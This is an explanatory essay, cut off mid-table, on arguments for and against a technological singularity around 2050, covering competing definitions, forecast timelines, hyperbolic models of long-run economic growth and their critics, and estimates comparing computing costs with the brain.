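# A singularity around 2050: the arguments for and against the date, and why they may convince without being felt

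## What is meant by a singularity around 2050

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast that ordinary expectations about the future fail. Since the 1990s, a number of computer scientists, philosophers and futurists have expected one around the middle of this century. Some extrapolate from the long record of economic growth. Others compare the falling price of computing with the capacity of the human brain, reason about machines that design better machines, or ask AI researchers when they expect machines to match people. Each line of argument has serious critics. Many people who find the reasoning sound still plan their careers and pensions as though it were false.

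Proponents use the word "singularity" for at least four different things, so a reader cannot weigh the arguments about the date without knowing which one they expect in 2050.

### Four things called the singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, and it entered this subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, a pioneer of computing, about accelerating technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This one-sentence remark is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it doesn't mention a date, a mechanism or thinking machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who started from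 the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would turn into a vertical line by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described something narrower in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". Unlike Ulam's acceleration, which involves a whole civilisation and its way of life, it could begin with a single machine, even if nothing else had been speeding up.

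Vernor Vinge (1993) connected the word "singularity" with superhuman machine intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that at this point "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers could already feel a wall across the future that they could not see past. A singularity in Vinge's sense is a limit on what people can predict. It could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He thought von Neumann had only been talking about ordinary progress, which, without superhuman minds, would end in a glut of technical riches.

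In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term to mean a merger of human brains with computers. He expects that around 2045 nanotechnology will connect brains to artificial neurons running on remote computers, giving people millions of times the computing power they were born with. He treats human-level AI as a separate development, which he expects by 2029. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the predictions in his 2005 book, he did not count even the early 2030s as a singularity, because human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough.

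Whether a singularity has happened by 2050 could depend on which definition is used. If automated laboratories were producing AI systems that design ever better successors, while human brains remained as they are today, Good's singularity would have happened but Kurzweil's would not. If genetic engineering had instead produced people far cleverer than anyone now alive, while computers had stayed roughly where they were, that would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Good's.

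The meanings can also conflict. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the "event horizon" (Vinge's limit on prediction) and the intelligence explosion. He found that the three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who uses a smooth curve to date inventions up to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge, because nobody is supposed to be able to predict what such minds will do. They also contradict Good, because progress ought to leave the old curve once machines do the research. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. One of them, the point on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow,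 is nearly the reverse of the others.

### Nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of 1/(1 − t), which equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no value at t = 1. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential function 2^t doubles with every unit of t and reaches 1,024 at t = 10, but it is finite at every value of t. Walsh points out that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

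A few writers take the mathematics literally. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, but adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent one. He uses "intelligence explosion" for the weaker case, a rapid rise to far beyond the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also sets aside the strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes Good's feedback loop as the core meaning, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor for the inability of present-day minds to comprehend so large a change.

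The objection that nothing in nature becomes infinite is correct, but it barely weakens the idea of a singularity. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and he complained that the name had led critics to dismiss the subject as unphysical. An economy that doubled every month for two years would still be finite, but it would be about 17 million times its original size.

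### The milestones and the gaps between them

Forecasters mostly do not forecast "the singularity". They put dates on more definite events, which newspaper reports then tend to treat as one event.

| Milestone | What it requires | What might still not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches skilled people across most intellectual work | The AI may cost more than the people, or fail at physical work |
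| Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Employers, laws and customs may keep people in their jobs |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people | Societies may choose not to use them that way |
| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field | Further improvement may be slow and hard |
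| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | The change may take many decades, as that one did |
| Explosive economic growth | World output grows many times faster than the few percent a year of recent decades | Growth may soon hit a ceiling, or people may adapt to it |

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use the terms HLMI and full automation of labour, both of which concern what machines could do, whether or not anybody deploys them. Definitions of AGI vary. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, while Kurzweil, on the radio programme Science Friday, described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do. A system might meet Chalmers's definition years before it met Kurzweil's. The milestones also need not be reached in a fixed order. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a collection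 of narrow systems, none close to general intelligence, could in principle bring it about.

Reaching the early milestones would not guarantee the later ones. Above AI, Chalmers places AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has a separate premise for each step: there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++, where "soon" means within decades. A reader can therefore accept the first premise and reject the last. Each premise also applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

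Walsh holds more or less that position. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, or roughly 2046 to 2056. He also thought a runaway improbable, because being good at a task is different from being able to make oneself better at it. People might have to build much of the superhuman machine by hand, and then do the same for its successor. The gap between capability and social effect gets less attention. Fisher and Severini treat whether AGI would transform society as separate from the technical questions, so knowing how a language model works does not settle it. They argue that people answer it mainly from their picture of how technology has changed the world before.

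### How to read a timeline

A forecast such as "AGI by 2040" greatly condenses a timeline, in which a careful forecaster spreads probability over the years when the event might happen and leaves some for the possibility that it never will. Here is an invented timeline for human-level AI.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 30% |
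| 2036–2040 | 12% | 42% |
| 2041–2050 | 14% | 56% |
| 2051–2100 | 24% | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | |

This forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The most likely single year is between 2031 and 2035, since each of those years has about a 4% chance, more than any other year. The cumulative chance reaches 42% by the end of 2040 and then rises by 1.4 points a year, so the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2046. Journalists could reasonably report this same forecast as "2030", "the early 2030s" or "2046".

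The median year is later than the most likely year because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed indefinitely, which gives the distribution a long late tail. There is no average year, because "never" cannot be averaged with dates. Someone who gives "never" a 60% chance has no median year either, but could without contradiction give the next decade a 10% chance and take precautions on that basis.

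Many well-known predictions give only part of a timeline. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, which puts his median before 2001. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which gives a window without saying which dates in it were most likely. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Together, these two statements put his median between 2040 and 2100, though quoting only one of them could make him look like a sceptic or an optimist.

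### From human-level AI to a singularity by 2050

Since the milestones are separate, a forecast for a singularity has to combine them. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to human-level AI by 2045. Suppose they also think that, if it does arrive by then, there is a 50% chance that runaway change follows within five years. The probability of a singularity by 2050 along this route is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

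The 50% is conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2045. The 40% leaves out other routes that would add to the total. Human-level AI might arrive in 2047 and run away at once, or the runaway might start from something else, such as the enhanced brains on Vinge's list. A slow runaway after an early start would also count, for example if human-level AI came in 2032 and runaway change followed fifteen years later, in 2047. If human-level AI came in 2040, the same delay would put the runaway in 2055, too late to add to the total, but people who said a runaway could never happen would still be wrong.

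The calculation also shows that evidence for one milestone can raise the forecast only so far. If AI systems keep passing harder tests until the forecaster is certain that human-level AI will come by 2045, the answer rises only from 40% to 50%, because the estimated chance that a runaway follows has not changed. Someone closer to Walsh, who gave the runaway only a 5% chance, would move from 4% to 5%. To change the estimate for the runaway, a forecaster needs evidence about whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, and how long experiments and chip factories hold things up. Some findings, such as a record of AI systems doing useful AI research, are evidence about both steps in a way that good examination results are not.

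### Why 2050, and who disputes it

Mid-century became the customary date partly because of Kurzweil, who reached 2045 by extending the trend in the price of computing, and partly because other forecasts were close to his. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that human-level AI would come by 2040 and intelligence far beyond it by 2050. AI researchers polled in 2012 and 2013 typically gave even odds of human-level AI by some year between 2040 and 2050. These forecasts agree less than they seem to, because they are for different events. The polls and Walsh's forecast are about human-level or superhuman AI, while Kurzweil's 2045 is for a merger that he places sixteen years after human-level AI. Adding a decade or two for the runaway to the polls' dates would give the 2050s or 2060s.

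As of December 2026, some leaders of AI companies consider 2050 decades too late. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman added that he saw one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which makes his singularity much closer to Ulam's than to Kurzweil's. The sceptics are a more mixed group, as Fisher and Severini found. Some think 2050 is much too early because they doubt that machines will reach general intelligence for a very long time. Others accept that machines may surpass people but reject any date because they deny that anything explosive would follow.

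## The argument from long-run economic growth

The argument from economic history begins with a pattern in the past, and AI comes into it only at the last step. It has three premises:

1. The world economy has grown faster and faster over thousands of years.
2. A loop drove this acceleration. More people and more wealth produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people and pays for more research.
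3. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI could restore it. An economy that can build and copy its workers can turn extra output into extra labour, whatever happens to birth rates.

If the premises hold, growth should start to accelerate again once AI can do most human work. The hyperbolic curves that people have fitted to historical data reach infinity at dates between 2004 and 2047.

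### From a growth rate to a date

An economy growing exponentially at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years and, as Walsh objects, never reaches a singularity. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

One equation covers both cases:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here Y is world output, a is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^B. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles in size. If B is 0.5, it rises by about 41% with each doubling.

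Integrating from today's output, Y₀, gives

1/Y^B = 1/Y₀^B − aBt

As Y goes to infinity, the left side shrinks to zero. The right side reaches zero when t = 1/(aBY₀^B). Since aY₀^B is today's growth rate, g₀, this simplifies to

time left = 1/(B × g₀)

At 3% growth, the time left is about 33 years if B is 1 and 67 years if B is 0.5. Counting from the end of 2026, those are dates of about 2060 and 2093. The infinity comes from doublings that shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to fit into a finite time:

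| Years taken, starting at 3% growth | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 23.1 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| Second doubling | 23.1 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Third doubling | 23.1 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Fourth doubling | 23.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| All later doublings together | no limit | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| Total | no limit | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Any B above zero produces a date. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reaches the same condition in a model of AI development, where the exponent on the right-hand side must exceed 1. The date is sensitive to the growth rate, though. If growth is 2% instead of 3%, the 33 and 67 years become 50 and 100.

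### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 the journal Science published an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. The three engineers guessed that people, because they can communicate, might cooperate so well that a larger population grows faster. Their best-fitting curve was

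population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is almost exactly the case B = 1. The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, 87% of the way through the year. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, later worked on the same problem, and both economists take the doomsday date as a joke. But the formula fit the data well, and for more than thirty years the real population was slightly above its projections.

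| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

In 1987 Umpleby reported in Science that population was still ahead of the curve, in a piece called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994. According to a physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, population diverged from the curve around 2000. November 13, 2026 passed last month, with roughly 8.3 billion people alive.

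The formula had begun to fail much earlier. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required it to keep rising, to 3.7% a year by 2000 and 14% by 2020, a rate at which a population doubles in about five years. Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they grew richer, not because of famine or plague, so greater prosperity no longer led to faster population growth. The formula had matched two thousand years of data, but those data gave no sign of this change because nearly every society until then had been poor.

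### Kremer's explanation

Kremer supplied an economic mechanism for the engineers' curve, which they had explained only with a guess about cooperation. His mechanism rests on two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. An idea costs no more to invent when a million people will use it than when ten will, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for anyone else. Technology should therefore improve at a rate proportional to the number of people alive. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology lets the land feed more people, the population grows until income per head falls back to its old level.

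In symbols, output is A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If income per head always returns to the same level, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is now research productivity per person, then

growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × p

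so the growth rate is proportional to the level, and B is 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual population growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. For the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, the line gives growth of 1.6% a year. If growth kept rising in proportion to population, the population would become infinite 63 years later, in about 2023. Kremer made no such forecast. In the fuller version of the model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones, so the acceleration eventually ends by itself.

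The model still predicts an explosion if, as a common objection holds, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and α is about two-thirds, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(2/3). B falls from 1 to about 0.67, which delays the explosion.

Kremer's second test was a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced when contact resumed after Columbus, and they were. In about 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles, and the people of Flinders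 Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

The ranking of the four regions is decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, but weak evidence for hyperbolic growth, because the ranking would be the same if population helped invention only a little. Four regions is also a very small sample, the regions differed in climate and soil as well as size, and the calibrated model predicted far too few people in the Americas.

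### Hanson's growth modes

Historians more often describe the past as a few long eras with upheavals between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled two million years of world output in that way, as a few steady exponentials. Each starts as a tiny part of the old economy and eventually outgrows it. The main ones were hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

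In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted curves to the history of economic growth. A sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson preferred a model with three exponentials, in which a new growth mode can displace the old one quickly or blend with it slowly. In that model, hunting economies doubled every 224,000 years and farming economies every 909 years.

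To estimate the date of the next mode, he assumed that the current one would multiply output about as much as some earlier mode had. The four-exponential model then gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode he used. The preferred model gave 1976 or 1996, and a different way of counting changed those dates to 2067 and 2075. If growth also sped up about as much as in earlier transitions, the new economy would double about every one to two weeks under the preferred model.

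A method that yields both 1963 and 2075 from the same history provides little evidence about 2050. Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. But the preferred model put the arrival of full industrial growth forty years later than it did when fitted to all the data. Hanson concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than timing.

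Even the predicted growth rates have since proved wrong. The preferred model predicted that a mature industrial economy, doubling every 6.3 years, would become dominant around 2020. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson also became less confident between versions. The May draft said the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the final text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says it "could see" one.

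### Roodman's random histories

Before Roodman began, Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* had extrapolated hyperbolic growth to a singularity around 2040, which Heylighen imagined as the moment the internet becomes a "global brain". Roodman, writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did the statistics properly. He wanted a model that allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, partly because he hoped randomness might keep growth from reaching infinity.

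In his model, output follows the hyperbolic tendency plus random shocks. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the level of output from which all later growth starts. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. Then he ran it forward 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in some runs and had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median year of explosion was 1527.

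Starting from 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance of no explosion was one in 10^69, so an explosion was almost certain even with randomness in the model. This figure assumes that the model has the right structure. Nearly all the real doubt is about that assumption, and Roodman says in a footnote that the calculation leaves it out.

His own test shows why. He refitted the model to the data up to a given date and measured how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. If the model were correct, the surprises would have been scattered evenly, but it underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

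The calm makes a large difference to the date. In a comment on a later critique, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. With that B, and ignoring the randomness, an economy 28 years from infinity should be growing at about 6.5% a year. The actual economy was doubling in 19 years, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same B gives about 50 years, or 2069. The 2047 date is therefore based on how fast an economy of this size should have been growing in 2019, judging by the previous twelve thousand years.

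### How good are the ancient figures?

All these models depend on numbers for times when hardly anyone was counting. Kremer took most of his from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Hanson's series also draws on that book. Roodman quotes the two compilers joking about their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often".

Using output instead of population doesn't help much, because for most of the timeline the two series are the same guesses in different units. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate ancient output by multiplying ancient population by a nearly constant income. Brad DeLong, the economic historian whose output series Hanson used, warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement among the authorities doesn't make their estimates correct.

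*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough critique of the data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological datasets that economists had not used and found the better-grounded ones at least weakly in tension with a hyperbola.

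A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the trend. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averaged 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, a clear acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed.

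Kremer argued that random measurement errors work against his theory. If someone underestimates the population in one period, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow more quickly than they did. He also found the pattern his theory predicts in three other sets of estimates. But neither argument rules out shared or systematic errors, which copying from one speculative paragraph would produce.

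Arithmetic alone still supports a loose form of the first premise. Four million people growing at even 0.1% a year for 10,000 years would have become 88 billion, so average growth before modern times must have been far slower than it has been since, even if the atlas's estimates are wrong. The data can't establish whether the growth rate rose gradually over those ten millennia or stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

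### One curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel prefers the view that growth leapt with the industrial revolution in what may have been a one-off change. In that case, there's no long-running law to extrapolate and less reason to expect another acceleration. He adds that Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times, and that it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key numbers is estimated from recent data.

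The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments under Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but counted this as losing only one data point. The figures since 1500 are much better, and he argued that continuous acceleration fits them well while a few separate exponentials fit them very badly. He added that a model made of several exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it's wrong. This somewhat weakens the evidence from Hanson's comparison of 1.8% against 10%.

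Roodman objected instead that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. A singularity requires only that B be above 0, so refuting Kremer's exact proportionality leaves the main question open. But he conceded more than Christiano did. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, gave real weight to the possibility that those episodes are over, and admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

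He also noticed that growth in jumps could be just as explosive as smooth acceleration. If Hanson's pattern continued, an economy doubling every few weeks would soon reach the next jump, and after that it might double in seconds. So the choice between a smooth curve and a series of jumps matters more for when something explosive could happen than for whether it could. A smooth curve gives a date, though an unreliable one, while two or three known jumps give almost no information about the next one, and Garfinkel's single jump gives none.

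### The slowdown and the missing link

Whatever shape earlier growth had, the last sixty years are hard to reconcile with a hyperbola. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: 1,000 years for the doubling ending in the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and finally 15 years for the one ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. Output is now at least eight times what it was in 1960. If B is 0.55, the growth rate should have roughly tripled since then, but it is no higher now than it was in 1960.

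A comment on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the similar point that the world has four times as many people as in 1880, but its economy does not grow four times as fast. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output accelerated over the past ten thousand years.

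Defenders of the argument have a good explanation, which is that growth accelerates only when every link in the feedback loop is present. Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. If it reinvests in everything except technology, its output doubles each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4, which is only exponential growth. If it reinvests in technology too, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and one more round of the same arithmetic gives 1,764.

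Output still pays for machines and research, but since birth rates fell, it no longer increases the supply of labour by producing more people. Davidson argues that this one change can explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why it has been steady in modern times. On this view, the theory predicts the slowdown, as Kremer's fuller model did in 1993. AI would then matter because an economy could again use its output to increase the supply of labour, by building more AI.

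This reply defends the theory but undermines the date. If the loop has been broken for decades, a curve fitted to the years when it worked cannot show when the explosion will come, because the curve assumes the loop never broke. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should follow the long acceleration or the recent stagnation, and adds that machines able to replace human labour could change the biological limits behind the slowdown. Roodman also warns that restoring the loop need not lead to abundance. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

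Restoring the loop would also not be enough to bring a singularity by 2050. If AI restored it in 2030, with growth at 3% a year and B at 0.55, the formula would put the explosion 61 years later, in 2091. For the formula to give 2050, growth would already have to be about 9% a year in 2030, so the economy would first need a jump like one of Hanson's.

Christiano describes how such a jump might happen if an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two. While it was small, nobody would see it in the world figures. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Economists have begun to look for signs of this, but the timing depends on when machines can do enough of the work to form such a sector, and ten thousand years of population estimates contain no information about that.

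## The argument from computing power and the brain

Another way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive is from the price of computing power. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and it does a finite amount of calculation. Calculation keeps getting cheaper, so at some point an affordable machine will do as much of it as a brain does, and human-level AI should follow soon afterwards.

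The date comes from a short formula:

years to wait = halving time of the price × log₂(calculation needed / calculation affordable now)

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times more calculation than anyone can afford today, and the price of calculation halves every two years. The price must then halve about 20 times, which takes 40 years. If the brain turns out to do a thousand times more calculation than expected, the price must halve another ten times, and the wait becomes 60 years. The wait is also 60 years if the original estimate of the brain is right but the price halves every three years. The predicted date is therefore much more sensitive to errors about the price trend than to errors about the brain.

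### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, much as robot vision programs do, so he counted the operations those programs needed and scaled the count up to the size of the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he still expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

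Moravec used chess to check the estimate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he calculated that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of a brain's processing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess. This is a weak test, because a hundredth or a tenth would have sounded just as plausible.

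The hardware arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech used Apple desktop machines to build a supercomputer that did 10 trillion operations a second, for about $5 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do as much. Neither led promptly to human-level AI. Grace (2015) records that by 2009 Moravec had moved his forecast later, to 20 or 30 years from then, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown.

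Moravec may have underestimated the computing power needed. Grace also quotes a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating the brain's network of firing neurons would take 10^18 operations a second, 100,000 times his 1988 figure. People also disagree about how wrong his forecast was. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats him as having predicted human-level AI for 2010. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Moravec's book gave this date for supercomputer hardware and seemed to expect AI's large effects between 2010 and 2030.

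### Kurzweil's curve and Modis's S

Kurzweil generalized the falling price of computing into a "law of accelerating returns", under which each technology helps people build the next, so progress compounds. By the time one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another is ready to replace it, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. He derived his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity from this law.

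Kurzweil's price forecasts were specific enough to check. Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Kurzweil calculated that the brain does 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match one brain in 2023 and ten billion brains by 2049.

In late 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card, the RTX 4090, that does about 83 trillion standard operations a second. That is about 52 trillion per $1,000, so Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 400. If we count the simpler 8-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks, the factor is about 50. His later figures need even faster progress. For $1,000 to go from buying one brain's worth of computing power to buying ten billion brains' worth in 26 years, the price of computing would have to halve roughly every nine months. If it halves every two and a half years, a common recent estimate, the same gain takes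 83 years.

Computing prices fell more slowly than forecast, but this doesn't refute the 2029 date, because AI companies don't train their systems on $1,000 computers and made up for the difference by spending far more. It weakens the case for a singularity in 2045 more, since Kurzweil relied on computing so cheap that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence.

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that growth in nature and technology follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. In 2002 he fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to lists of turning points from the big bang to the present. Kurzweil also plotted these lists as evidence of acceleration. Modis preferred the S-curve and concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak and would soon decline.

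The standard S-curve has the growth rate

r × (1 − N/K)

where N is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When N is 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, which no one would notice in real data. Kurzweil therefore can't infer from a long exponential that no ceiling exists. Modis has to show that the slowdown has begun, and his evidence is a list of turning points that depends on which events historians consider important. Kurzweil's theory also allows for any number of S-curves, provided a new one always starts in time. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than he forecast, which counts against his rate, but it has kept falling.

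### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the calculation needed to run a brain, but modern AI systems also need training. They are neural networks, whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random and improve over huge numbers of practice examples. This takes far more calculation than answering one question afterwards. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the argument around training by asking when somebody could afford a training run large enough to produce transformative AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, or 20–30% a year.

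Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that she assumed the artificial version would have to be ten times larger, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's.

The cost of training then depends on how many examples the network needs and how long each one lasts. Cotra called the second quantity the "effective horizon length", meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. Guessing the next word in a sentence gives an answer in about a second, while running a research project may take months. With 22 trillion examples of 1,000 seconds each, the total is

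10^16 × 2.2 × 10^13 × 10^3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 operations

Nobody knew the right horizon, or whether this was the right comparison at all, so Cotra used six "anchors" and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, lists them:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
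| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
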